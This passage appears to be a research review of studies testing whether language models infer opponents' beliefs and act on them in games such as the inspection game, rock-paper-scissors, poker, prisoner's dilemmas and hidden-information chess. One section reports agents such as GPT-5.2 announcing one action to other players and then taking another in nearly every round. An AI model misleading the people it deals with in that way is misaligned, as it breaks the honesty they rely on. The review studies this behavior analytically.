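Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared models with 251 people in two repeated games. Mentalization is the ability to infer what others believe and intend. They collected the models' data between August and October 2025. All the opponents were programs, though the people thought they were playing another person.

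In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. Working pays off if the employer inspects, and shirking pays off if it doesn't. The participant played the employee in all 150 rounds. The employer was a program that the researchers had fitted to earlier human play. It learned from the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices shaped the employee's expectations.

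An employee who tosses a coin earns half the maximum payoff on average, whatever the employer does. The 67 people in this game earned 54.5% of the maximum, not significantly different from GPT-5's 53.3%. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 earned 37%, DeepSeek's chat model 36% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 28%.

DeepSeek did poorly because it shirked in almost 99% of rounds, so the employer learned to inspect in nearly two thirds of them. GPT-4.1 shirked almost as often. This might have worked against an opponent who never learned. GPT-5 and the people varied their choices enough to avoid this problem, but they did only slightly better than a coin toss, so good performance in this game may depend as much on being hard to predict as on predicting the employer.

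The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with 184 other people. Each person played 40 rounds against each of three opponents, while each run of a model faced only one of them. The researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models tend to favor some of the usual names. The level-0 opponent followed its own past habits and ignored the player, the level-1 opponent learned from the player's moves, and the level-2 opponent also took account of the player's learning. (The numbering starts one step lower than in *Beyond Successful Play*, whose order-0 opponent already learns from the player.)

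GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents, and DeepSeek scored lower than people overall. A win added 1 point to the score and a loss subtracted 1. With each step up in the opponent's level, people's average score per round fell by 0.03 points and DeepSeek's fell by 0.23, while GPT-5's rose by 0.06.

GPT-5 did better against more sophisticated opponents, possibly because those opponents were responding to its own moves, which it knew. If GPT-5 worked out how an opponent was responding, it could predict that opponent better than one whose choices depended on habit and chance. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but they don't test it.

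The comparison with people also favors the models in some ways. The models saw a written record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit. People had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds in rock-paper-scissors or four in the inspection game. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have made the comparison stronger.

### Fitting models of reasoning to the choices

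To find out how the players were reasoning, Sohail and colleagues compared several formulas by how well they predicted each group's choices. In the simplest learning formula for the inspection game, reinforcement learning, the employee repeats actions that have paid off and has no belief about the employer. In fictitious play, the employee forecasts the employer's next move from its past moves. Influence play adds a second-order belief, about what the employer expects the employee to do:

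new forecast = old forecast + η × (employer's move − old forecast) + κ × (employee's move − employer's expectation)

The forecast is the probability that the employer will not inspect. The employer's move counts as 1 if the employer did not inspect, and the employee's move counts as 1 if the employee worked. Each move otherwise counts as 0. The constants η and κ set how strongly each surprise changes the forecast. When κ is zero, the formula becomes fictitious play.

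For example, suppose the old forecast is 0.5, with η = 0.3 and κ = 0.1, and the employer does not inspect. The first correction adds 0.15. If the employee worked and the employer had put the chance of that at 0.4, the second correction adds 0.06, and the new forecast is 0.71. The second correction makes sense because an employer who has just seen more work than expected has less reason to inspect.

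Influence play gave the best predictions for both people and GPT-5. Reinforcement learning did best for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, while none of the learning formulas predicted Gemini's choices better than a fixed probability of working. (Prompts that asked these three models to predict the employer's move first led to more sophisticated fits.)

A formula can perform better than the alternatives and still describe the player badly, so the researchers used each best-performing formula to simulate new games and compared the results with the real games.

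| Player | Best formula | Worked: actual | Worked: simulated | Switched action: actual | Switched action: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 34% | 35% | 46% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34% | 32% | 53% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 5% | 59% | 4% | 9% |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 1% | 66% | 0.4% | 7% |

The formulas for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek fail badly. A player who learned from payoffs would have started working, because shirking succeeded in only about a third of rounds. Both models kept shirking, so the fit is not evidence that they were learning from rewards.

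GPT-5's fit is much better, but GPT-5 switched between working and shirking more often than the simulation did. Influence play predicts some switching. After the employee works, the second correction raises the forecast that the employer will not inspect, which makes shirking more attractive, and after the employee shirks, the correction makes working more attractive. However, a player who liked to alternate would show some of the same pattern without any belief about the employer. GPT-5 did alternate more than chance predicts. A player who worked in a random 34% of rounds would switch about 45% of the time, while GPT-5 switched 53% of the time.

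People with a higher κ switched more and earned more, as the theory predicts. This further check was not possible for the models, because copies of the same model were almost identical and so varied too little to test whether κ had the same meaning for them.

The fits in rock-paper-scissors raise similar questions. For people and DeepSeek, the best-fitting formula has the player keep a probability for each level of reasoning the opponent might use and update it during the game. GPT-5's choices were better fitted by a simpler formula, in which the player also reasons at several levels but uses a rule of thumb to decide how much to trust each one. Without the penalty for extra parameters, the two formulas fitted GPT-5's choices equally well.

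The researchers used the updating formula to estimate which opponent each player thought it was facing. At the end of a game, the estimated probability of the correct level was above the one-in-three chance rate for both GPT-5 and people, and it was higher for GPT-5. This analysis covered only players whose choices fitted the deepest level of reasoning, which included 174 of 188 GPT-5 participants and 80 of 184 people. (Each GPT-5 participant was really three separate games joined together, because each run had faced only one opponent.)

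These probabilities are estimated from the players' moves, without asking GPT-5 what it believed. In a related analysis, Sohail and colleagues excluded the 45% of rounds in which the formula gave no level a probability above one half. They then checked whether participants who responded at the right level more often also scored higher. The correlations were weak in every group, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It is therefore hard to say how much of GPT-5's high score came from identifying its opponent.

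### Good play without second-order beliefs

The choice of candidate formulas also affects the conclusion. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) instead searched for formulas with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs to improve their score. A program scored well if it was simple and predicted a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors.

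Four models and 411 people from an earlier experiment played games of 300 rounds. Some opponents followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats their own previous move. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the rule-following opponents more often than people did, mainly because they found the opponents' patterns sooner, but people eventually reached similar win rates. The open model gpt-oss-120b got worse as the game went on.

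All the players generally did worse against opponents that adapted. The simplest program that fit each group well tracked the opponent's past moves but did not consider what the opponent expected the player to do, which may explain the worse results. The programs for the stronger models kept more detailed records than the program for people, which counted how often the opponent made each move. The Gemini programs counted how often one move followed another, and GPT-5.1's program kept an even more detailed table.

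GPT-5.1 can therefore look like a player without second-order beliefs in one study, while the closely related GPT-5 looks like a player with them in another. The opponents explain part of the difference, since second-order beliefs don't help against an opponent that follows a fixed rule. The candidate formulas may explain more. Most of Wang and colleagues' programs also learned how well each move had scored after each combination of both players' previous moves. This makes the player's own last move relevant even if the player has no beliefs about the opponent's beliefs. Sohail and colleagues had no such formula among their candidates for the inspection game, which may be part of the reason influence play ranked first.

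A formula may predict a model's moves well but still describe the wrong process, so neither study can identify how a model reached its choices. Wang and colleagues note this limitation of their own programs.

### Inferring a belief and using one

*Beyond Successful Play* asks the model directly about its opponent's beliefs and compares the answers with the opponent's actual beliefs, rather than fitting formulas to choices. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 recorded histories of up to ten rounds and let it reason before answering. Because the histories were fixed, a bad answer in one round could not change the evidence in the next. They used three tests to distinguish between following a known rule, inferring a belief, and using a belief.

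In the first test, the prompt gave the opponent's exact learning rules and starting point. GPT-5.4 had to update the opponent's state after every round from its own previous answer. Its probability for the opponent's next action was within 0.001 of the correct value in 52 of 54 rounds. The other two rounds had no valid answer because one sequence broke off early. GPT-5.4 got all the opponent's internal numbers right in only 46 of the 54 rounds, but it could clearly do this kind of reasoning when it knew the rules.

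The second test left out the rules and the opponent's identity, as in ordinary play. In 216 rounds from 24 new matches, GPT-5.4 estimated both the opponent's belief about the player and the opponent's next action. Its belief estimates had an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 0.5. These correspond to typical errors of about 16 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

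A constant answer does well here because the opponents' beliefs were usually close to 0.5. GPT-5.4's reports could still contain some information. If the true beliefs in two rounds are 0.4 and 0.6, reports of 0.2 and 0.8 move in the right direction but are twice as far off as a constant 0.5. Reporting a belief did not reliably help GPT-5.4 forecast the opponent's action. Its forecasts had an average squared error of 0.059 when it also reported a belief and 0.064 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

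The researchers trained a predictor on other matches. Given the same histories as GPT-5.4, it had a forecast error of only 0.019, so GPT-5.4's errors were not simply the result of unpredictable opponents. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the predictor's training had given it information about what the opponents are usually like.

The third test replaced GPT-5.4's own report of the opponent's belief with the true one, in 54 rounds from six matches. The squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.043 to 0.015. It chose the best action in 52 rounds instead of 36, an increase from 67% to 96%. (The match with the success rate in the first test is a coincidence.)

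The supplied beliefs helped because they were correct. GPT-5.4 made much worse choices when the researchers gave it beliefs from other matches than when they gave it the true ones. With a win scored as 1 point and a loss as −1, its expected payoff per round was 0.30 points higher with the true beliefs than with beliefs from other matches, and 0.19 points higher than with its own reported beliefs. Its own reports, though inaccurate, were apparently of some use, since they gave a payoff about 0.11 points higher than beliefs from other matches.

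A correct belief is fairly easy to use in this game. If the seeker expects the hiding player to choose action 1, the seeker will probably choose action 1 too, so the hiding player should choose action 2. The third test therefore shows that GPT-5.4 can make this short inference, but not that it can reason through several layers of beliefs. The sample is also small, and choices on recorded histories may differ from choices in live play.

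An earlier experiment found a similar gap with opponents that did not adapt. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) built a rock-paper-scissors agent from GPT-4o that proposed theories about its opponent, tested their predictions and acted on the best one. It won about three quarters of rounds against most opponents with simple rules, but had little success when the opponent's next move depended on who had won the last round.

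When the researchers told the agent the opponent's rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven opponents. It still lost to the most complex one, whose rule took 352 words to describe. The agent did almost as well when it had to choose the rule from a list of seven. Considering more of its own theories did not help, and raising the temperature to make them more varied made its play worse. The agent could test a theory and act on it, but it often failed to think of the right one.

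### Can both findings be right?

GPT-5's success against recursive opponents is compatible with GPT-5.4's poor belief reports, because in a game with two actions a player only has to know which action the opponent is more likely to take. Without help, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in two thirds of rounds, compared with the one half expected from guessing.

This can produce payoffs of the size seen in the inspection game. Suppose the better action wins 70% of the time. A player who finds it in two thirds of rounds wins

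2/3 × 0.70 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.57

of them. GPT-5 earned 53% of the maximum against the employer, so its result would not require precise knowledge of what the employer believed.

The rock-paper-scissors results are harder to explain this way, because GPT-5 did well there against all three opponents and best against the most sophisticated one. However, GPT-5 chose its own moves in that task and could see how the opponent reacted, whereas GPT-5.4 read histories in which the player's moves were already fixed. Identifying one of three types of opponent is also easier than estimating an opponent's exact belief in every round.

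The two studies also used different versions of the model, so some of the disagreement could reflect a real difference between the versions. A direct test would have one model play Sohail and colleagues' games and then, in separate runs with the same histories, report what the opponent expects. The opponents are programs, so researchers could check those reports against the programs' beliefs.

### Notes about poker opponents

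A model normally has no record of earlier play except what its prompt contains. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) gave some agents a file where they could write notes between hands of poker. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 100 hands in each session. Lin and Hou varied whether the agents had this file and whether their prompt included advice on poker strategy, and ran five sessions for each of the four combinations.

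The researchers rated the agents' notes on a scale from 0 to 5. A note with nothing about a particular opponent scored 0, a description such as "aggressive player" scored 2, and a prediction of what the opponent would do in a given situation scored 3. To score 5, a note had to include a belief about the opponent's beliefs, such as that the opponent had adapted to the agent's raises.

The average maximum score was 3.0 for agents with memory and poker strategy advice and 2.8 for those with memory alone. Every session without memory scored 0. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for opponent models to develop, and that the advice is not needed.

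The result without memory is less informative than it looks, because the ratings came from memory notes, which the agents without memory were not allowed to write. Those agents may still have formed opinions of their opponents while thinking about a hand. The instructions also differed in other ways. Agents without poker advice were told to track their opponents, so the notes were not entirely unprompted. A fairer test would ask every agent to write down its view of each opponent, then let only some agents keep what they wrote.

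Claude rated the notes, and GPT-4o gave the same score to about 80% of a sample, so the scale can be applied consistently. But a note rated as sophisticated can still be wrong. Lin and Hou compared 56 descriptions of opponents with how those opponents actually played, and only 31 (55%) pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than chance. However, stronger descriptions tended to be about players who behaved more unusually.

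Part of the problem may be that the agents had little to learn about each other. All three players were copies of the same model, so many apparent differences between them could have been luck with the cards. The notes may also have influenced play. Among agents given poker advice, those with memory followed a standard cautious strategy in 67% of their opening decisions, compared with 79% for those without memory. But the change in an agent's behavior after it first described an opponent was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that models will write detailed theories about their opponents if they can keep notes, but it provides little evidence that those theories are accurate.

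### Watching without playing

When a model only watches a game, lucky moves cannot mask a poor understanding of the players. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) showed three older models 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors between two programs and asked them to name both players' strategies from a list of 19. The list included rules that reacted to the other player as well as fixed mixtures of moves. The models could look back at 50 rounds at most.

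OpenAI's o3 named both strategies correctly in 57.5% of rounds when one player always chose paper and the other favored rock, and in 41.5% when both players used mixed strategies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 21.5% and 0% of rounds, and GPT-4o mini never named both strategies correctly.

In the third game, one player chose from a fixed mixture and the other countered its opponent's previous move. Here o3 was right in only 0.5% of rounds and Claude in 1%, hardly better than guessing. The models' explanations suggest they failed because they mostly counted how often each player made each move and looked for the closest mixture on the list. But a player who counters every move also has steady frequencies, so the counts make it look like a player with a fixed mixture. To recognize the rule, the observer has to compare each move with the other player's move in the previous round.

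This study is small, with only three match-ups. Naming a rule is also harder than exploiting it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the stronger models, which are also newer, consistently beat several opponents that reacted to the previous round. They could do so by learning which move usually came next, without having to name the opponent's rule.

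## Do language models act on their beliefs in games?

Language models are often bad at turning their beliefs about an opponent into moves, but a mismatch between belief and move can have several causes, some of which have little to do with the belief.

### Measuring the gap as a lost payoff

A model's moves can depart from its stated belief or from its internal one, and either mismatch is a belief-action gap. The experiments on people mostly counted how often a move was a best response, which treats every mistake alike. Yet a seeker in hide-and-seek who believes the hider will choose action 1 with probability 0.51 loses almost nothing by choosing action 2, while a seeker with a belief of 0.99 loses nearly everything at stake. To take account of this, researchers can calculate the expected payoff that the player gives up:

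loss = highest U(a) − sum of π(a)U(a) over all actions a

Here U(a) is the expected payoff of action a given the player's belief, and π(a) is the probability that the player chooses it. With a belief of 0.7, the seeker expects +0.4 from action 1 and −0.4 from action 2. If this seeker chooses action 1 60% of the time, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the loss is 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32 per round, compared with zero for a player who always best responds.

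This calculation assumes the belief is correct. If researchers know the opponent's real strategy, they can also calculate what the player would have gained by best responding to the belief, and the gain may be negative. Suppose the hider really chooses action 1 with probability 0.4. Always choosing action 1 then earns −0.2 per round, while the 60% mixture earns −0.04, so this seeker loses less by not fully following its mistaken belief.

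### Why a model might not follow its belief

The belief that researchers measured may not be the one the model used to choose its move. Or the model may hold that belief but fail to work out the best response to it. It may also have an aim other than the payoff in the prompt, such as treating the other player fairly, and the move can be right for that aim.

Games with a dominant action help to separate these explanations. In a one-shot game, a model that passes up the dominant action either has miscalculated or has another aim. Researchers can also give the model a belief and check whether it best responds, as most models did when Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli told them how deeply their opponent reasoned. Other aims are harder to rule out, because calculating a lost payoff requires assuming which payoffs the player cares about.

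### Payoffs in the matrix games

Sobotka and colleagues compared their three open models' play in 1,000 repeated matrix games with the best response to the models' internal beliefs. The best response earned significantly more for every model and did better in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play, while best responding to its internal belief would have closed more than 97%. Best responding to the models' stated beliefs would also have beaten their actual play.

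The 95% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the researchers compared the best response with the model's action probabilities, and a model that gives the better action a probability of 0.99 still does slightly worse than a player who always chooses it. With two actions, best responding therefore counts as a gain whenever the belief points to the better action, however small the gain. The 34.4% figure is more informative. It means that Llama put about 67% of its probability on the better action on average, with games weighted by their stakes. The overall conclusion was the same when the researchers used each model's most likely action instead of its action probabilities.

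The random payoffs also allow a test that the researchers do not discuss. When all payoffs are independent draws from the same range, one of the model's two actions is dominant in half of all games on average. In the study's own sample prompt, for example, B gives the model a higher payoff than A whatever the opponent does. The choice of action also affects the model's payoff more in these games, on average, than in the others. A player who chose the dominant action whenever there was one, and chose at random otherwise, would therefore close more than half of the gap between random and optimal play.

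Llama fell well short of that. Unless it did worse than a coin toss in the other games, it must often have passed up an action that was best whatever it believed about the opponent's next move. One possible explanation is that the prompt said players might adapt their strategies, so a model could have accepted a lower payoff now to influence later rounds, even though the opponents' strategies were in fact fixed.

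A simpler explanation is that Llama favors the action labeled A. When A was the best response to Llama's internal belief, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When B was the best response, the probability Llama gave B was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favored A when the researchers listed B first in the prompt, so it was not just favoring the first option. A player who chose the better action 90% of the time when it was called A and 44% of the time when it was called B would choose the better action 67% of the time overall, which is about Llama's rate.

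GPT-5.4 mini favored B instead, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, showed little bias. GPT-5.4 mini also came close to best responding to its stated beliefs in games with two actions. Doing so fully would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of those games, compared with 28.1% of games with three actions. These figures are not exactly comparable with the 95% for the open models, because a model that puts all its probability on the right action has no gain left to count. But the higher figure for three actions suggests that a model can act on its beliefs in the simplest games and still have trouble doing so in slightly larger ones.

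### Changing the belief inside the model

Sobotka and colleagues tried to change the model's internal belief to test whether it affects the move. A probe's weights mark a direction in the space of activations. The researchers added a multiple of those weights to the model's activations while it processed the prompt, a technique called steering. In poker, for example, they pushed the model towards believing that an opponent held a higher card, then compared its action probabilities with those in a game where the opponent did hold such a card and bet accordingly.

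In the matrix games, steering brought the models' actions closer to this target in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the rate was about 50%. Steering also failed in The Chameleon, but the researchers had to use their cruder measure of the secret word there instead of a trained probe.

The matrix-game result is evidence that the probe's direction has some causal influence on the move, but it's less clear why the influence is so weak. When one action is dominant, a new belief about the opponent should not change the choice, so even a perfect player would respond to steering in only some games. The direction that best predicts a hidden fact may also differ from the one that later layers use.

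The hidden facts could still be decoded from the final layers, so the information is at least still there when the model chooses. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. We would expect this order if the model infers the type before it chooses, but the order doesn't prove that the choice depends on the inference.

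A simple correlation between beliefs and actions cannot show whether a model acts on its beliefs in these games. The payoffs are random, so the best reply to A is sometimes A and sometimes B, and even a perfect player's probability of playing A would have a correlation near zero with its belief that the opponent would play A. For Llama's internal belief, this correlation was less than 0.15 across games.

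### Writing the belief into the prompt

Sobotka and colleagues also wrote each model's internal belief into the prompt as text. This greatly changed the models' action probabilities but did not reliably raise their payoffs. It did weaken Llama's bias towards the letter A, making B more likely when B was the best response.

This is the study's clearest evidence that the models have trouble working out a best response. In the matrix games, the internal belief was accurate enough for nearly optimal play, and the model could now read it. Comparing two actions takes only four multiplications, two additions and a comparison, but the model had to answer immediately. In the hide-and-seek experiment, GPT-5.4 could reason first, and it chose much better when researchers told it the opponent's true belief. The models and games differ too much to attribute the contrast to reasoning alone, but the contrast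 is consistent with the letter bias being small in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Better moves with a less decodable opponent

Models can play well even when their beliefs are hard to decode. In the tests with two opponent types, Sobotka and colleagues measured how often the models chose the best response to the opponent's true type when the prompt included the payoffs. Both this rate and the accuracy of the models' beliefs fell from the one-step version to the two-step version. The type was hardest to decode in the three-step version, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 32B 86%, both higher than in the one-step version.

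The researchers suggest that the models may have used the opponent's past moves and the payoffs directly, without working out the opponent's type. The one-step and two-step prompts also list possible strategies for the opponent, which may have misled the models.

Another possible explanation lies in the games themselves. In the three-step version, each type plays an equilibrium strategy. When that strategy is mixed, the model's two actions are equally good against it. In the study's sample prompt, for instance, both actions are worth about 6.4 points against the first type. If either action counted as correct in such games, a model could get a high score without any inference.

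### Belief and choice within a reasoning trace

When a model reasons before it answers, researchers can watch its beliefs and choices develop together. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model, in 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each game lasted 30 rounds against one of five fixed opponents. The model saw the last ten rounds and knew only that the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round.

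The researchers split the model's written reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the text off and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about which strategy the opponent was following and one about what the model would do. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. These are stated beliefs, since the model is responding to a question, but they show how its answer would change as the reasoning goes on.

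Beliefs usually settled before choices did. In a typical trace, the model's belief reached its final value 29% of the way through when the opponent always defected, and 88% of the way through when the opponent played tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. The choice typically settled at 98%. For all five opponents, changes in belief also predicted later changes in the choice better than the reverse. This supports the idea that beliefs guide choices, but the researchers did not alter a belief to see whether the choice would change. The belief and the choice could also both depend on the same sentences about the game's history.

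The model sometimes found the right answer and then abandoned it. In 94.6% of the rounds against tit for tat where the model ended with the wrong opponent, it had named the right one earlier. In one round, it was almost certain of tit for tat from about sentence 50 to sentence 67, then reread one of its own old defections and changed its answer within eight sentences. The 94.6% figure may overstate how often the model abandoned a settled belief, because its answers fluctuated and about half of them already named tit for tat before any reasoning.

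### When does a wrong belief matter?

The same study shows that a wrong belief can hurt the model's results or do no harm, depending on the opponent. The table gives the probability of the right answer before and after the model's reasoning.

| Opponent | Best action | Opponent identified | Best action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 0.02 → 0.88 | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Always defects | Defect | 0.91 → 0.96 | 0.34 → 0.94 |
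| Moves at random | Defect | 0.00 → 0.26 | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| Grim: defects forever after one defection | Cooperate until the first defection | 0.10 → 0.21 | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.71 → 0.35 |

Against the random player, the model can mistake the opponent for one who always defects and still choose well, but the same mistake loses points against tit for tat. Mutual cooperation gives 3 points per round, or 3/0.3 = 10 points on average with a 70% chance of continuing after each round. Defecting throughout gives 5 points once and then 1 point per round, or about 7.3 on average. Even when both players have just defected, returning to cooperation gives an average of 7 points, compared with 3.3 for defecting forever. Reasoning made the model's choices against tit for tat worse. As defections accumulated in the history, the model increasingly mistook tit for tat for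 an opponent who always defects, and so kept defecting.

The model has a similar loss against the grim opponent, despite its high score. After the model first defects, this opponent never cooperates again, so defecting becomes the best reply in every later round. The model gets credit for defecting in those rounds, even though its own first defection made that the best reply.

That defection may still have followed from a sensible belief. Until someone defects, the grim opponent plays exactly like one who always cooperates. A player who considers the two equally likely should defect, because defecting earns an average of 5/0.3 = 16.7 points against the cooperator and 7.3 against the grim opponent, or 12 overall, compared with 10 for cooperating. Defecting is still the worse choice if the opponent turns out to be grim. Judging the model by the opponent's true strategy therefore fails to separate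 points lost because the model didn't know that strategy from points lost because it acted badly on what it did know.

### Playing a character

Researchers who use models to simulate people face a related problem, because a model may describe a character's behavior one way and play the character another. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this with the trust game in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* The first player has $10 and decides how much to send to a second player, who receives three times that amount and can return as much of it as they like. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B played the first player in the role of 50 invented people.

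The beliefs in this study are about the characters the model plays, not an opponent. For example, the researchers asked a model to rank age groups by how much money they would send, and compared the ranking with the amounts it sent when playing people of those ages. The prompt told the model to act in line with its character and did not tell it to earn as much as possible. A generous character may send money without expecting any back, so a lost payoff would not measure the mismatch between the model's stated beliefs and its actions.

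The rankings matched the simulated behavior only moderately. When the models estimated amounts in dollars, they also exaggerated how much the characters' traits mattered. Explaining the rules of the trust game before asking did not improve the match overall.

The researchers then put beliefs into the role-playing prompt, using either the model's own ranking or an altered version that had a correlation of 0.8 or 0.2 with the original. The table shows how closely behavior followed the ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

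| Ranking in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with the model's own) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Reminding the Llama models of their own beliefs made their behavior more consistent, but the same reminder removed the relationship between beliefs and behavior in Gemma. The altered rankings had little influence on most of the models, which is a problem for researchers who want to simulate a population that differs from the model's assumptions. The exact numbers deserve little weight because many traits have only a few levels, and a trait with two levels can only give a correlation of 1 or −1. Two of the three models also followed the heavily altered ranking more closely than the slightly altered one, which is hard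 to explain except as noise.

Mannekote and colleagues also asked the models to forecast how much a character would send over six rounds to a second player who always returned $1, $3 or $5 if they had enough. The forecasts mostly became less accurate for later rounds. The prompt described the second player's behavior exactly, so the models were failing to predict their own play.

### Confident captures in hidden-information chess

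A model can choose the best action given its beliefs and still do badly because those beliefs are wrong. *Confident at the moment of action* describes an example from a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another. On every turn, the model gave its move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces to which it had given a probability above one half of being the royal piece, but only one was the royal piece. Capturing the royal piece wins the game at once, so these captures were consistent with the model's stated beliefs. The beliefs themselves were poorly calibrated. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. With well-calibrated probabilities, at least 31 of the 62 captures would have taken the royal piece on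 average.

Captures are a harsh test, because a piece that an opponent leaves open to capture is less likely to be the royal one. But the model's beliefs were also worse than assigning equal probabilities to all of the opponent's pieces when the researcher scored every turn after the opening. No method the researcher tried reliably beat equal probabilities against this opponent, not even a program with full access to the game's internal state, so a well-calibrated player would have spread its probabilities widely.

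Other models did better, though on very few captures. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 confident captures. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 7 of 24, and in 4 of 10 with a larger token limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 4 of 8, too few captures to tell whether it was overconfident.

The study separately measures whether models' actions are consistent with their beliefs. Of the 91 pieces Flash-Lite captured, 73.6% stood on squares it had not listed as possible locations of the royal piece. The paper treats this as a belief-action gap, but a player may sensibly capture an ordinary piece to gain an advantage. Better evidence would be a turn on which the model could have captured the piece it considered most likely to be royal but made a weaker move.

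In one game, Flash-Lite gave a 70% probability that the royal piece was on one square, 20% that it was on another, and 0% that it was on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece turned out to be royal, so the model won the game even though its belief had ruled out that square.

### Beliefs, plans and announcements

When players can talk before they move, researchers might also mistake what a player says for a belief. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose its real action. Afterwards it rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. Only the trust rating is about what other players will do, since the plan states the agent's own intention and the announcement is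 a message meant to influence others.

An agent can break its announcement and still act on its beliefs. In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Each diner pays only a fifth of the cost of their own dish, so the expensive dish is worth 8.4 to them and the cheap one 4.6, whatever the others order. Ordering the expensive dish is therefore the best response to any belief about the others' orders. When GPT-5.2 agents played together, they broke their announcements 96.7% of the time, typically by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one.

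Llama 4 Maverick agents broke their announcements 98.4% of the time in the opposite direction, announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Ordering the cheap dish lost each agent 3.8 points per round, but the Llama agents still earned 2.99 points each, compared with 2.00 for the GPT-5.2 agents. No belief about the other diners' orders in that round makes the cheap dish the better choice, so they must have miscalculated, valued the group's result or hoped to encourage cooperation in later rounds.

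In both groups, when agents broke their announcements, they nearly always did what they had privately planned. Shi and colleagues call this premeditation, but note that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The prompt for the final choice also repeated the plan, which probably encouraged agents to stick to it. In another game, where every player is penalized if nobody volunteers, GPT-5.2 followed its plan in only 4.5% of the cases where it broke its announcement. Some of its changes of plan may have been sensible responses to the other players' announcements.

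Trust ratings are a poor substitute for beliefs about actions. The Llama diners gave each other an average rating of only 1.07, although nearly all of them ordered the cheap dish in every round. The ratings measured whether a player was expected to lie or follow through, so a player who always does the opposite of what they announce would rate poorly despite being easy to predict. When one Claude Opus 4.6 agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 as they began to announce their orders truthfully, even though they ordered the expensive dish throughout.

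Earnings could be very unequal in groups that mixed models. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points per round, compared with 2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs.

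Believing the announcements would not by itself explain Llama's losses, because the expensive dish is the better order even when everyone else orders the cheap one. Llama would also need a reason to reciprocate. In groups made up only of Llama agents, it ordered the cheap dish while the others were announcing the expensive one, which suggests it was not taking announcements at face value. Asking each agent to predict the others' orders just before it chose its own would show whether Llama was deceived or ordered the cheap dish expecting the others not to.

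## How can one test whether a reported probability guides a decision?

If we measure the belief-action gap as a lost payoff, we assume that the player's goal is to earn the points described in the prompt. Economists can assume this fairly safely when they pay people money. For a language model it is a guess, so a test of whether its beliefs guide its choices should work whatever the model's goals are.

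Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose such a test in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (later retitled *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*). The researcher gives a model evidence about something only the researcher knows, such as whether a patient is ill, and asks how likely it is to be true. In a separate run, the model sees the same evidence and makes a decision. If the reported probability is the belief behind the decision, the data should satisfy two conditions.

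### Agents who are nearly rational

A test that required the best action every time would fail almost everyone. The revised version therefore allows for an agent who chooses each action a with some probability π(a), and picks these probabilities to maximize

sum of π(a)U(a) over all actions a − C(π)

Here U(a) is the expected value of action a given the agent's belief, and C is a fixed convex function that penalizes some mixtures of actions. One such function produces the logit response that researchers often fit to choices in games.

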